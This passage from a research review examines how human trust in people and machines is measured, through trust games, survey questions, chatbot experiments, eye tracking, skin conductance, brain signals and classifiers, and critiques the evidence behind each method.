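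Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 had done. The new senders passed $5.36 on average, barely more than the first group, and got back $6.46. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey of later experiments, which found that senders get back about as much as they send. Sending money is therefore a bad investment, which suggests that senders have other motives as well.

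### Generosity, risk and betrayal

One of those motives is generosity. A sender may give money away because it triples in value for the receiver, even if she expects nothing back. In *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000), James Cox proposed a way to separate generosity from trust. One group plays the ordinary game, and a second plays a version in which receivers can't return anything, so trust can't be a reason to send money.

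sending due to trust = average sent in the ordinary game − average sent when nothing can come back

In a third version, receivers get money that no sender chose to give them. If receivers return less there than in the ordinary game, the difference measures reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

Cox's early data showed no significant trust. Senders passed an average of $6.00 in the ordinary game and $5.81 when receivers could not return any money. The version Cox published in 2004 did find trust. EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* reports that 26 of 32 people sent money in the ordinary game, compared with 19 of 30 when receivers could not return any, and that the amounts were larger in the ordinary game. An online replication with American participants by Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, also found that senders passed less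 when receivers could not respond. It did not confirm Cox's finding about reciprocity, because receivers who got money automatically returned about as much as those whose partners had chosen to send it.

The subtraction works for groups, but it can't show how much of one person's $6 was a gift unless that person plays both versions. Small amounts are especially hard to interpret. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, in *Understanding Trust*, used a version in which the sender had $50 and the receiver started with nothing. Sending $12.50 leaves both players with $37.50 before the receiver does anything, so someone might send that much just because they dislike inequality. The amount people sent was related to the return they expected only when they sent more than a quarter of their money. Sapienza and colleagues regard smaller amounts as something like charity.

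Another motive is appetite for risk. If two people expect the same return, the more cautious one may send less. The evidence is mixed. Sapienza and colleagues cite studies in which risk-averse people sent less, but *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) cites others in which choices between paid lotteries did not predict how much people sent.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser suspected that trusting a person also differs from taking an ordinary gamble because people hate being betrayed. In their experiment, the first player could take a sure $10 or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second player decided between $15 each and a split that gave the second player $22 and the first player $8. In another version, chance decided the outcome and the second player just received the money. In the simplest version, chance decided and there was no second player.

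Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the first players how likely the good outcome would have to be before they would take the chance. They compared each answer with a probability that was already fixed but unknown to the player. If that probability was lower than the player's minimum, the player got the sure $10. Otherwise the gamble went ahead. This gave players no reason to overstate or understate their minimum.

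| Who decides the outcome | Second player affected | People answering | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | no | 25 | .37 |
| Chance | yes | 29 | .32 |
| The second player | yes | 31 | .54 |

Someone who cared only about average earnings would accept any probability above .29, since 15 × .29 + 8 × .71 is about 10. People came fairly close to that when chance decided, but wanted much better odds when a person did. If people value money in proportion to its amount, the averages imply that getting $8 through betrayal felt about as bad as getting $4 by bad luck. That estimate is rough, since the groups were small and the satisfaction of having trust rewarded may offset some of the displeasure of being betrayed. But *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

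The question about minimum probabilities is designed to exclude people's expectations of others. A cynic and an optimist can both require a probability of .54, even if the cynic thinks the actual probability is .10 and the optimist thinks it is .80. In the investment game, both expectations and dislike of betrayal affect the amount sent. Someone who sends little may have a low opinion of other people, or may think fairly well of them but dread being betrayed.

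### What survey questions predict in the game

Glaeser and colleagues tested whether people who say they trust others also send more money. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a trust game for money. After the students met their partners, senders could pass up to $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent.

None of ten broad questions about trusting attitudes was significantly related to how much people sent. But an index of answers to the standard trust questions correlated at .34 with how much people returned as receivers. The students who said others could be trusted were apparently describing how trustworthy they themselves were.

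Questions about specific behavior predicted sending better. Students who said they often lent money or belongings to friends, or left their hallway door unlocked, sent somewhat more (r = .22). Two fairly precise questions about trusting strangers also predicted sending. So even in this study, the problem was vague questions rather than self-report in general.

The same students put a price on an envelope addressed to them and containing $10, which an experimenter would drop somewhere. A high price suggests that a student trusts whoever finds the envelope to send it on. The prices correlated only .16 with the amounts students sent in the game, less than answers to the questions about past behavior did. Economists who object that trust questionnaires don't predict the game have to explain why this paid measure of trust hardly predicts it either.

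Fehr and colleagues doubted that results from Harvard undergraduates applied to everyone, so they added a paid game to a survey of a representative sample of Germans. Interviewers collected the decisions, and the researchers mailed the payments. Each player had €10, and the researchers doubled whatever either sent to the other. Answers to some trust questions, but not others, matched people's behavior as first movers. According to Sapienza and colleagues, survey answers in this study and a similar one of Dutch households were related to trusting but not to trustworthiness, the reverse of the Harvard pattern.

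Sapienza and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. They had 502 business students in Chicago play both roles and, in between, paid them for accurately predicting how much a receiver would return for each possible amount sent. Answers to the standard survey question were related to those predictions when the amounts sent were large, so the question does seem to capture what people expect of others. The amount sent reflects generosity and attitudes to risk as well as expectations, which weakens its relation to the survey answer. The students also tended to predict that others would behave as they did, which could explain why people at Harvard who reported more trust returned more.

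Sapienza and colleagues concluded that the best measure of trust in the game is the return people expect on large amounts, not the amount they send. This partly follows from their definition of trust as a belief about how likely someone is to behave well. The conclusion is still awkward for anyone who prefers games because they doubt what people say. The recommended measure is what people say they expect, although they are paid to say it accurately.

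Other economists have tried to find survey questions that could replace paid games. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues selected questions on trust, risk, generosity and other preferences by how well they predicted choices in paid experiments in Germany. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many of the questions predicted paid choices there too, though not always strongly. The best predictors were hypothetical versions of the games, which ask people what they would do without paying them.

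That result suggests that how concrete a question is matters more than whether real money is at stake. Asking someone how much of $10 she would send to a stranger is a better predictor of what she will do than asking whether she is a trusting person. Kosfeld and colleagues also used a statistical method to group measures whose results vary together. The hypothetical choices fell into the same group as the paid ones, while people's general descriptions of themselves formed a separate group. Across all the preferences they studied, the self-descriptions better predicted differences between individuals, such as who smokes or invests, and the paid choices better predicted differences between countries. Kosfeld and colleagues do not say which method is better overall.

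### When the receiver is a machine

Researchers who study trust in AI have adapted the trust game by replacing the human receiver with a machine. Unlike a human receiver, a chatbot has no obvious use for the money it keeps. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, which makes it harder to apply methods from human games to machines.

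How much people send to a machine depends partly on who gets the money it keeps. If nobody does, a generous sender has no one to be generous to, and may send less to the machine than to a person even if she expects the same return from both. If another participant gets the money, generosity can again affect how much she sends. Aversion to betrayal could lead her to risk more on the machine than on a person who is equally likely to pay her back, if she thinks of the machine as a kind of lottery.

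People can therefore send equal amounts for different reasons. Suppose someone sends $6 to a stranger, $2 of it as a gift, and $6 to a machine, none of it as a gift. She is risking $4 on the stranger's honesty and $6 on the machine's response, but comparing the amounts sent would suggest that she trusts them equally.

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer addressed part of this problem in a 2020 experiment, *Trust in humans and robots*. They programmed robots to return money as human players had in earlier games, so that human and robot receivers would be equally generous. In one version, the robot's decision also affected another person's earnings. People invested similar amounts in humans and robots but reported different social emotions after the game. The similar amounts are consistent with equal trust, but also with a mixture of motives that happened to balance, and the difference in emotions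 is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

### A chatbot in six countries

A much larger experiment used a language model as the receiver and also asked people about their trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted for about four minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food.

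The researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed. For some people it had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and took varying amounts of time to answer, while for others it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone. Separately, they made it either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task. This made four versions, and about 600 people used each one.

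Afterwards, participants answered three questions: how much they trusted the AI system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. They also received 100 points worth real money and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximize its own points and that nobody knew how it made its decisions.

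A participant who took those instructions literally and wanted to earn as much as possible should have sent nothing, because a receiver that maximizes its own points gains nothing by returning any in a game played once. Anyone who sent points must have doubted the description, expected the chatbot to return some anyway, or cared little about losing them. The amount sent therefore partly measures how people understood the instructions.

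People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more human than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale, but in the trust game they sent both almost exactly the same number of points, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations between any of the humanlike versions and the least humanlike one. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

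Neither the questionnaire nor the game showed a change in trust, but this is only weak evidence that they measure the same thing. Two unrelated measures would also agree if the change in the chatbot affected neither. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust might really have stayed the same because the humanlike versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. They don't report whether people who expressed more trust also sent more points, which would be a more direct test of agreement.

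The results varied by country. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan one of the humanlike versions lowered it. For these two countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe changes in self-reported trust but not in the amounts people sent in the game. The two measures might therefore diverge, but the evidence is weak. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The analysis also produced 108 estimates (three comparisons for each of six outcomes in six countries), and about five of them would look significant by chance alone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present the country results as exploratory.

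The experiment can't show whether people trust a chatbot more or less than a stranger, because no one played with a human receiver. Four minutes of conversation about cooking also gave participants little basis for guessing how the chatbot would divide points.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

The philosophers who hold that people can rely on machines but not trust them would not call any of this trust. Everett and colleagues trace this view to the idea that trusting someone means expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from them, which an AI system doesn't have. Some of these philosophers consider talk of trusting AI dangerous as well as mistaken.

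Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat a machine as a social partner is a separate question from whether it deserves to be treated as one. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In a study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon." This finding is weak support, because people also say that they trust a rope or their brakes without attributing goodwill to either. The broader reply is sound as a claim about psychology, but it does not address the philosophers' claim about what trust means. Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute, since an agent can help someone achieve a goal without wishing them well.

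The dispute still affects how to interpret the game. If people see the machine as a mere device, sending it money is a gamble and should be compared to a lottery with the same odds. Sending little would then mean that the sender expected a poor return or disliked risk, not that they feared betrayal, except perhaps by the people who built the machine or ran the experiment. If people see the machine as a partner, they may hold back because they fear betrayal, as they do with strangers, even when they think the odds are good.

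Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method could help settle which description fits. Researchers would ask people what chance of a good outcome they would require if a machine were making the decision. An average near .32 would suggest that people treat the machine like a lottery, and one near .54 that they treat it like a person who might betray them. The answer might differ between a spreadsheet formula and a chatbot with a name. Researchers would learn more about this question from these answers than from the amount people send.

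### Sending money and accepting advice

For most uses of AI, sending money is a poor substitute for accepting advice. The insurance clerk wants to know whether the system has read the date on a claim form correctly, which in Mayer and colleagues' terms is a question about ability. The sender in the investment game has to judge the receiver's benevolence and integrity instead, because returning money takes almost no ability. The clerk could reasonably believe that a chatbot would return half her money but misread a third of the forms.

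A sender in the game also has to commit the money before the receiver does anything, which makes the decision more like delegating a task than taking advice. Since there is no advice to evaluate, the game can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Generosity can also account for a good part of the money people send, but it isn't why anyone accepts the software's date on a claim form.

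People's moral judgments of an adviser may not determine how much they use its advice. Everett and colleagues describe a study in several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments about as much after hearing from either.

Researchers can put money at stake without the investment game by tying payment to the machine's accuracy, as Dietvorst and colleagues did when they let people choose whether to be paid based on a model's forecasts or their own. The investment game is better suited to machines whose incentives may conflict with the user's interests. For example, a shopping assistant that earns a commission on what it recommends may be able to identify the best vacuum cleaner, but the customer has to decide whether to trust it to recommend that one.

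## The case for gaze, bodily and brain signals

Some researchers record gaze, sweating, heart rate or brain activity while people use a machine. These signals are continuous, and people don't have to stop working to provide them. If the insurance clerk fills in a questionnaire after 50 forms, she gives one rating for the whole batch. An eye tracker could show at which form she stopped comparing the AI's answers with the originals.

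De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) warn in *Learning From the Slips of Others* that asking people how much they trust a machine can also change their view of it, because it makes them reflect on that trust. Recording people's choices avoids this problem, but two people can make the same decision to rely on a system even if only one of them thinks it is trustworthy, as Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Bodily or brain signals might distinguish these two cases.

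Some engineers also want to use these signals to build machines that respond to changes in a user's trust as they happen, which would require a constant estimate of trust. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe this goal in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*.

### Gaze and checking

Eye tracking relies on the idea that people who trust a machine check it less, and some experiments fit this well. In one that Stites and colleagues describe, people spent more time watching an automated parking system when they reported trusting it less. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites another in which the automation often failed to raise an alert when it should have. Its users glanced at its task more often while it was silent, presumably because they no longer took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

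Researchers have to decide in advance which looks count as checks. When a machine controls a process, looking at the process usually means supervising the machine. But the clerk has to read the AI's written advice to use it, so a long look at the answer could mean that she doubts it or that she finds it helpful. Looks at the claim form are better evidence of checking.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a paper from NASA and Old Dominion University. They used Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. People who rated the automation's performance higher looked less often at the task it was handling, but ratings for process and purpose showed no such relationship. This is plausible, since a glance can show whether a machine is working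 properly but reveals little about how it works or why its designers built it. Gaze may therefore capture only one part of trust, even if it is a good measure.

In a review that is part of a doctoral dissertation, Patton found an average correlation of −.14 between trust and monitoring over what Patton counts as four studies. One of the four correlations, from an experiment by Pak and colleagues, was positive, at .35. That experiment did not track eyes. Participants could ask for additional information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion, and Patton argues that opening and digesting this information takes far more effort than a glance. Without that experiment, the average correlation is −.31, so trust would account for about 10% of the variation in monitoring. Patton concludes that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust.

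This conclusion rests on the three remaining correlations, which come from two papers and only 41 people. Two of the correlations (−.25 and −.27) describe the same 35 people, and the third (−.41) describes six. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.55 to slightly above zero. The conclusion also depends heavily on leaving out Pak's experiment. If it is included and each of the four correlations is weighted by its number of participants, the average is only −.04.

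Factors other than trust also affect how much people look at a machine. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked less at the automated task as their other work increased, although their trust stayed the same. In a similar experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked less as their workload rose, but their trust fell, so a researcher who took fewer looks as a sign of more trust would have got the direction of the change wrong.

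Boredom and screen layout could make gaze misleading in the same way. A bored security guard may stop watching an alarm panel that he considers useless. He may also look at the panel less after it moves from the middle of the screen to a corner, even if his opinion of it hasn't changed.

Eye tracking is more reliable for measuring whether people check the AI's answers. If the clerk accepts an answer without looking at the form, she has not verified it. But eye tracking can't show whether she trusted the AI, had no time or no longer cared.

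### Skin conductance and heart rate

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* explains that the sweat glands on the palms and soles respond mainly to emotional arousal, probably because damp hands grip better when the body prepares to act or flee. Researchers attach two electrodes to the fingers and measure both the slowly changing conductance level and the brief rises above it. People do not consciously control this response, so they can't easily adjust it out of politeness, as they might a rating.

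Researchers infer trust from signs of arousal. Someone who distrusts a machine expects it to fail, so they should be tense or alert while it works. Consistent with this, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that lower skin conductance goes with more trust in automation. They take the lower conductance as a sign of less emotional arousal and mental effort.

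But mental effort can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Akash and colleagues cite an experiment by Khawaji and colleagues in which both trust and mental load affected the skin conductance of people communicating by text chat. A change in conductance alone would therefore not have shown which of the two had changed.

Studies of drivers show that many things other than trust affect skin conductance. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* describes an experiment on real roads in which drivers did a spoken task at three levels of difficulty. Their skin conductance rose with each level in every age group. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* reports higher skin conductance when an automated car stopped for an unexpected event than when it made an expected stop. A passenger could be startled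 by a stop she thinks was right. Even when no machine is involved, almost every task raises skin conductance, deep breaths and body movements produce bursts, and people at rest have one to three bursts a minute for no apparent reason.

Heart rate is even harder to interpret. Only the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls sweating. The heart also responds to the parasympathetic system, which slows it down, so a faster heart rate can come from more sympathetic activity or less parasympathetic activity. In the experiment with the unexpected stop, heart rate did not differ significantly. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses* notes that heart rate often jumps when drivers enter a tunnel. It treats both heart rate and skin conductance as indicators of workload, but another team could record the same signals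 in an automated car and report them as distrust.

Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart that compared heart measures with trust ratings and behavior. The measures showed little agreement. This may be partly because the heart measures covered the 20 seconds after each incident, long enough for several reactions to blend together. Stites and colleagues also suspect that heart rate reflects stress or workload more than trust.

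Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory came to a similar view. An earlier review from the laboratory had found several physiological measures suitable for aviation, where it helps to have a measure that doesn't distract the pilot. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) still left these out, arguing that they all reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. They used questionnaires and behavioral measures instead.

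The decision is defensible, but the reason for it would also count against some behavioral measures. In the same study, pilots under a higher mental workload were more likely to accept the automation's prompts, so compliance didn't measure trust alone either. But compliance matters to the Army whatever its cause, whereas sweat on a pilot's fingers matters only as a sign of something else.

### The brain's response to a machine's mistakes

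Brain signals may be more specific. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity many times a second. The response to a single event is usually too faint to see, so researchers average the recordings from many similar events to get an event-related potential.

When people make a mistake in a fast task, their brains typically produce two electrical responses. The first, called the error-related negativity, is a dip in voltage at the front and center of the scalp within about a tenth of a second, often before the person has had time to reflect. Many researchers think it signals a mismatch between the expected and the actual result. The second, a positive wave called the error positivity, seems to depend on the person noticing the mistake.

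Similar responses occur when people watch someone else make a mistake. De Visser and colleagues reasoned that people should also respond this way to a machine's mistakes, and that the response should be larger if they had expected the machine to be right. A large response would then be a sign that the observer had trusted the machine.

They tested this with the flanker task, in which a person reports the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. The 19 people in the analysis sometimes did the task themselves and sometimes watched an algorithm do it. Two of the four algorithms were right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. They told participants that top programmers had written one algorithm at each accuracy level and poor programmers had written the other. After each block of 160 trials, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9.

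The algorithms' mistakes produced both responses. The early dip was about the same for all the algorithms. The positive wave was larger after mistakes by the 90% algorithms (6.3 microvolts) than after those by the 60% algorithms (3.6 microvolts). It was also larger when participants reported more trust. De Visser and colleagues saw this as the first evidence that the brain's error responses could be used to study trust in algorithms.

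However, reliability affected both the ratings and the brain response, and the analysis that linked the two did not hold reliability constant. People may have rated the 90% algorithms higher because those algorithms performed well, and reacted more strongly to their mistakes because the mistakes were rare. The two measures would then rise together even if, for any one algorithm, people who trusted it more reacted no differently from people who trusted it less.

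Stites and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, and correlated the brain responses with trust ratings separately for each algorithm. They replaced the arrows with the letters S and H, and again used algorithms that were right 60% or 90% of the time. At each accuracy level, one algorithm was equally good at both letters and the other was better at one of them. For instance, the uneven 60% algorithm was right 80% of the time on one letter and 40% of the time on the other.

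| | de Visser and colleagues | Stites and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early dip after a machine's mistake | present, similar at both levels of reliability | absent |
| Positive wave that follows | larger for the 90% algorithms | present, similar at both levels |
| Later positive wave | not reported | larger for the 90% algorithms |
| Relation to trust ratings | positive for the wave that follows the dip | one of 12 correlations significant, and negative |

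Both experiments found a brain response that was larger when a reliable algorithm made a mistake, but the response was different in each. Stites and colleagues suggest that letters and arrows may require different kinds of processing. They had not predicted the later wave and decided to analyze it after seeing how large it was, so their result still needs to be replicated directly.

They also compare the later wave to the P300, a brain response that appears when people watch for rare events. In their experiment, participants' brains seem to have responded to the machine's mistakes more as surprising events than as errors. Kohn and colleagues likewise describe EEG signals from people monitoring imperfect machines as signs of surprise and violated expectations. Surprise is related to trust because people are surprised when something they counted on fails, but they can also be surprised by a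 rare event they have no stake in.

The correlations with trust ratings are the most discouraging result. The only significant one was a correlation of −.49 between the later wave and trust, for the uneven 60% algorithm. It would not have been significant in a two-sided test with the same correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate correlations, but it does not support the idea that a person's brain response reveals how much she trusts an algorithm.

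The correlation also ran in the opposite direction to the one de Visser and colleagues had found, and each direction has a reasonable explanation. A strong response may mean that the person trusted the machine and had expected it to do better. It may also mean that the person took the mistake seriously and would trust the machine less afterward, which is close to how Stites and colleagues explain their result. The review *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* misreports de Visser's correlation as showing that a stronger response means less trust. Unless researchers know which explanation applies, they can't tell from a strong response whether someone trusts the machine or is about to stop trusting it.

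### Blood flow in the brain

Active brain regions need more oxygen, so more blood flows to them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change with a magnetic field, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects it with light shone through the scalp. Researchers draw inferences about trust when other studies have linked the active regions to trust or to judging other people.

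Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016), in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, used fMRI to compare advice from a human with advice from a machine. In the scanner, 24 people searched 64 X-ray images of luggage for a knife. Before each image, an adviser described as an expert recommended searching the bag or clearing it. Half the participants believed the adviser was a person, and half believed it was a machine. Participants then accepted or rejected the advice and learned whether they had been right. They started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each wrong decision. The advice was right only 60% of the time, and every wrong recommendation was a false alarm.

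When people received bad advice, their use of the advice dropped more if they thought it came from a human than if they thought it came from a machine, the opposite of what Goodyear and colleagues had expected. Brain imaging showed accompanying differences in regions such as the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction, which other researchers have linked to judging people's character, and in the posterior insula, which is involved in sensing one's own bodily state. Goodyear and colleagues also tested whether earlier activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, and concluded that the precuneus and the insula drove the rest of the network.

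Both groups saw the same kind of advice on the same bags, so the comparison is fairly clean. However, the brain activity is weak evidence that participants were judging the adviser's character, because a region that is active when people judge character may also be active when they do other things. The analysis compared advisers, good and bad advice, and earlier and later trials, but not people who reported more trust with people who reported less. With only 12 people for each adviser, that comparison could hardly have been reliable.

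fNIRS requires only a cap, so researchers can use it while people drive or work at a screen. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* lists four brain areas that studies have often linked to trust and reasoning about other people. It adds that the results are difficult to combine, because researchers use different tasks and define trust differently.

*How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* found that the fNIRS signal, which reflects blood flow in the brain, tracked perceived risk as the traffic around an automated car became more complex. Perceived risk was higher toward the end of the drive, yet people reported more trust afterward than before. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire captured a lasting form of trust, which grew as people became familiar with the car and saw it deal with a hazard. Anyone who used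 the fNIRS signal as a measure of distrust would have concluded that trust was falling, although people said it had risen.

### Teaching a computer to recognize trust

Since no single signal is specific to trust, many researchers look for a combination of signals. They cut a recording into short stretches, label each one (as "trust" or "distrust," for example), and calculate its features, such as average skin conductance or the strength of a brain rhythm. A program called a classifier then learns which features go with which label, and the researchers test it on stretches not used in training. Inaccurate labels limit how well the classifier can detect trust.

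Akash and colleagues labeled their data by how accurate the machine was. Participants repeatedly saw a report from a simulated car sensor, either "obstacle detected" or "clear road," and chose to trust or distrust it. The sensor was always right in some trials and right only half the time in others. The researchers labeled all data from the trials where it was always right "trust" and all data from the other trials "distrust." They justified this by noting that several hundred people online had, on the whole, trusted the sensor when it was reliable and distrusted it when it was not.

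The classifiers correctly labeled 71% of the one-second stretches from EEG and skin conductance when they used the same 12 features for everyone, and 79% when the researchers chose the features separately for each of the 45 people. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 55% to 100%.

The good and the faulty trials came in separate blocks, so a classifier could have done well by detecting growing fatigue or a slowly drying electrode instead of distrust. Half the participants had the blocks in the opposite order, but that doesn't solve the problem, because each classifier learned from one person's data. The stretches of data also overlapped by half, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so many test stretches shared half their data with stretches the classifier had learned from.

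*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used people's own ratings as labels. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Over four days they used four versions, which were right 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with "I trust this autonomous system." This produced 2,304 ratings.

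The researchers calculated 680 features from heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, mouse clicks and questionnaires about participants' backgrounds. A statistical model built from these features accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings from trials it was not trained on. Its predictions were typically off by about 13% of the slider's length.

That accuracy is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it came from bodily signals. The features also included how often people agreed with the system, which version they were using, and how much they said they had relied on its recommendations. Some participants also gave consistently high ratings and others low ones, so a model could predict part of the variation by identifying people from their background questionnaires. Comparing the full model with one that used only the clicks and questionnaires would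 show what the sensors added.

Labels also limit what a classifier's success can show. If a classifier trained on trust ratings predicts them well, bodily signals can stand in for those ratings, which is useful if the aim is to stop interrupting people. But this doesn't show whether the ratings were accurate, so it doesn't resolve doubts about questionnaires. If people politely overstate their trust, the classifier learns to predict the overstatement.

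*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a program trained on people's decisions. It used their faces and skin conductance to predict whether they would trust recommendations from an AI or from a doctor in an app for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Predicting a decision early could be valuable, for example to warn a tired user. But the decisions the program learned from don't show whether someone followed the AI out of trust or out of haste. Akash's labels have a similar flaw, because they mark a participant as distrustful whenever the sensor is faulty, even if she hasn't noticed.

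It is also unclear whether these programs work for new people. In Akash's experiment, the list of 12 features did about as well for 12 people whose data had not been used to choose it, but each of them still needed a classifier built from their own labeled data. Rindfuss and colleagues tested new trials by the same 12 people and left tests on new people to future work. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* uses a separate model for each person, because the EEG features that change with trust were expected to differ between individuals.

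Applying these methods to new tasks is a harder test. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, August 2026) treats trust as a hidden state that develops over time. Participants did a version of the same satellite task and rated their trust every 30 seconds. The model's estimates correlated more closely with those ratings than the estimates of two simpler models did. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind are still limited in how well they carry over from one application to another. A program that recognizes trust in a satellite analyst may have learned to detect careful study of satellite images, which would not help it recognize trust in an insurance clerk.

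### Holding the other causes fixed

Defenders of these measures can reply that a good experiment keeps workload, surprise and screen layout the same while trust varies. The better studies do some of this. Akash and colleagues kept the room at a steady temperature and asked participants to keep their hands still. Stites and colleagues periodically asked participants whether the algorithm's last answer had been right. Participants answered 93% to 97% of these questions correctly in every condition, so inattention probably does not explain the differences in brain response. Goodyear's experiment randomly chose which participants to tell that the adviser was a machine, as did the experiments by Logg and colleagues on advice-taking. But Goodyear's groups had only 12 people each, so they could easily have differed in other ways too.

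Surprise is difficult to hold fixed in this way, because a reliable machine necessarily makes mistakes less often than an unreliable one. Researchers would have to change trust without changing the number of mistakes. De Visser and colleagues did this with their stories about good and bad programmers, since the algorithms in each pair made equally many mistakes. The stories had no detectable effect on the brain responses, but they also stopped affecting the trust ratings after people had watched each algorithm once, so there was little difference in trust for the brain responses to reflect. Stites and colleagues told half their participants which letter an algorithm handled better, and this changed neither the brain responses nor the ratings. Both experiments suggest that people base their trust on what they see a machine do, which makes it hard to vary trust while keeping the machine's behavior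 the same.

One possible solution is to have one group watch a machine do well and another watch the same machine do badly, then show both groups an identical series of answers the next day. Any difference in their responses to the first few mistakes would then reflect what they expected of the machine, not how often it was failing at that moment. This would not separate expectation from surprise, since people with higher expectations would still be more surprised by the mistakes.

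Researchers also need to test directly whether these signals can distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. Neither flanker experiment could test this, because participants only watched the algorithms and never decided whether to follow them. Researchers could take people who all accept an AI's advice under time pressure, use their signals to predict who is accepting it reluctantly, and then remove the time pressure. If the signals are informative, the people predicted to be reluctant should be the ones who start rejecting advice.

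Even a signal that passed this test would be most useful in the laboratory, where researchers can control its other causes. These measures were attractive because they could supposedly follow trust during real work, where nobody controls those causes. The clerk's skin conductance might rise because she has spotted a mistake by the AI, because the next form is complicated, or because her manager has walked in.

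## Do people who report more trust rely more?

To test whether trust questionnaires and behavioral records measure the same thing, researchers can check whether people with higher trust scores accept the same system's output more often. In most studies they do, but only slightly more often. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana et al., 2023) also describes the relationship as generally positive, with a strength that varies widely.

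### Twenty-five correlations

The main review of this evidence, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that the average correlation across people between trust and reliance (which it calls "dependence") was quite low. So people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton's 2023 dissertation sets out an earlier version of the review in detail. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of that field's main annual conference for papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and also recorded behavior, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton excluded papers that reported only how accurate people were, because accuracy doesn't show how often someone followed the machine. This left 14 articles on trust and reliance in general. Excluding correlations with monitoring, Patton's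 table lists 25 correlations from ten papers. They range from −.23 to .71 and average .15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance.

The extremes of that range are weak evidence because they come from small samples. The highest correlation, .71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people, so the true value could lie anywhere from about −.2 to .97. Muir and Moray also found a correlation of −.16, again with six people. The lowest correlation, −.23, comes from 18 people in Lee and Moray's work on automatic controllers.

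The average has problems too. Many of the 25 correlations come from the same participants, so they are not independent. One paper, by Chien and colleagues, supplies two correlations from 360 people and three from groups of 120, which may well be the same 360 people divided up. Patton calls .15 a weighted average, but it is the unweighted mean of the 25 correlations. Weighting them by number of participants would give Chien's paper about half the total weight.

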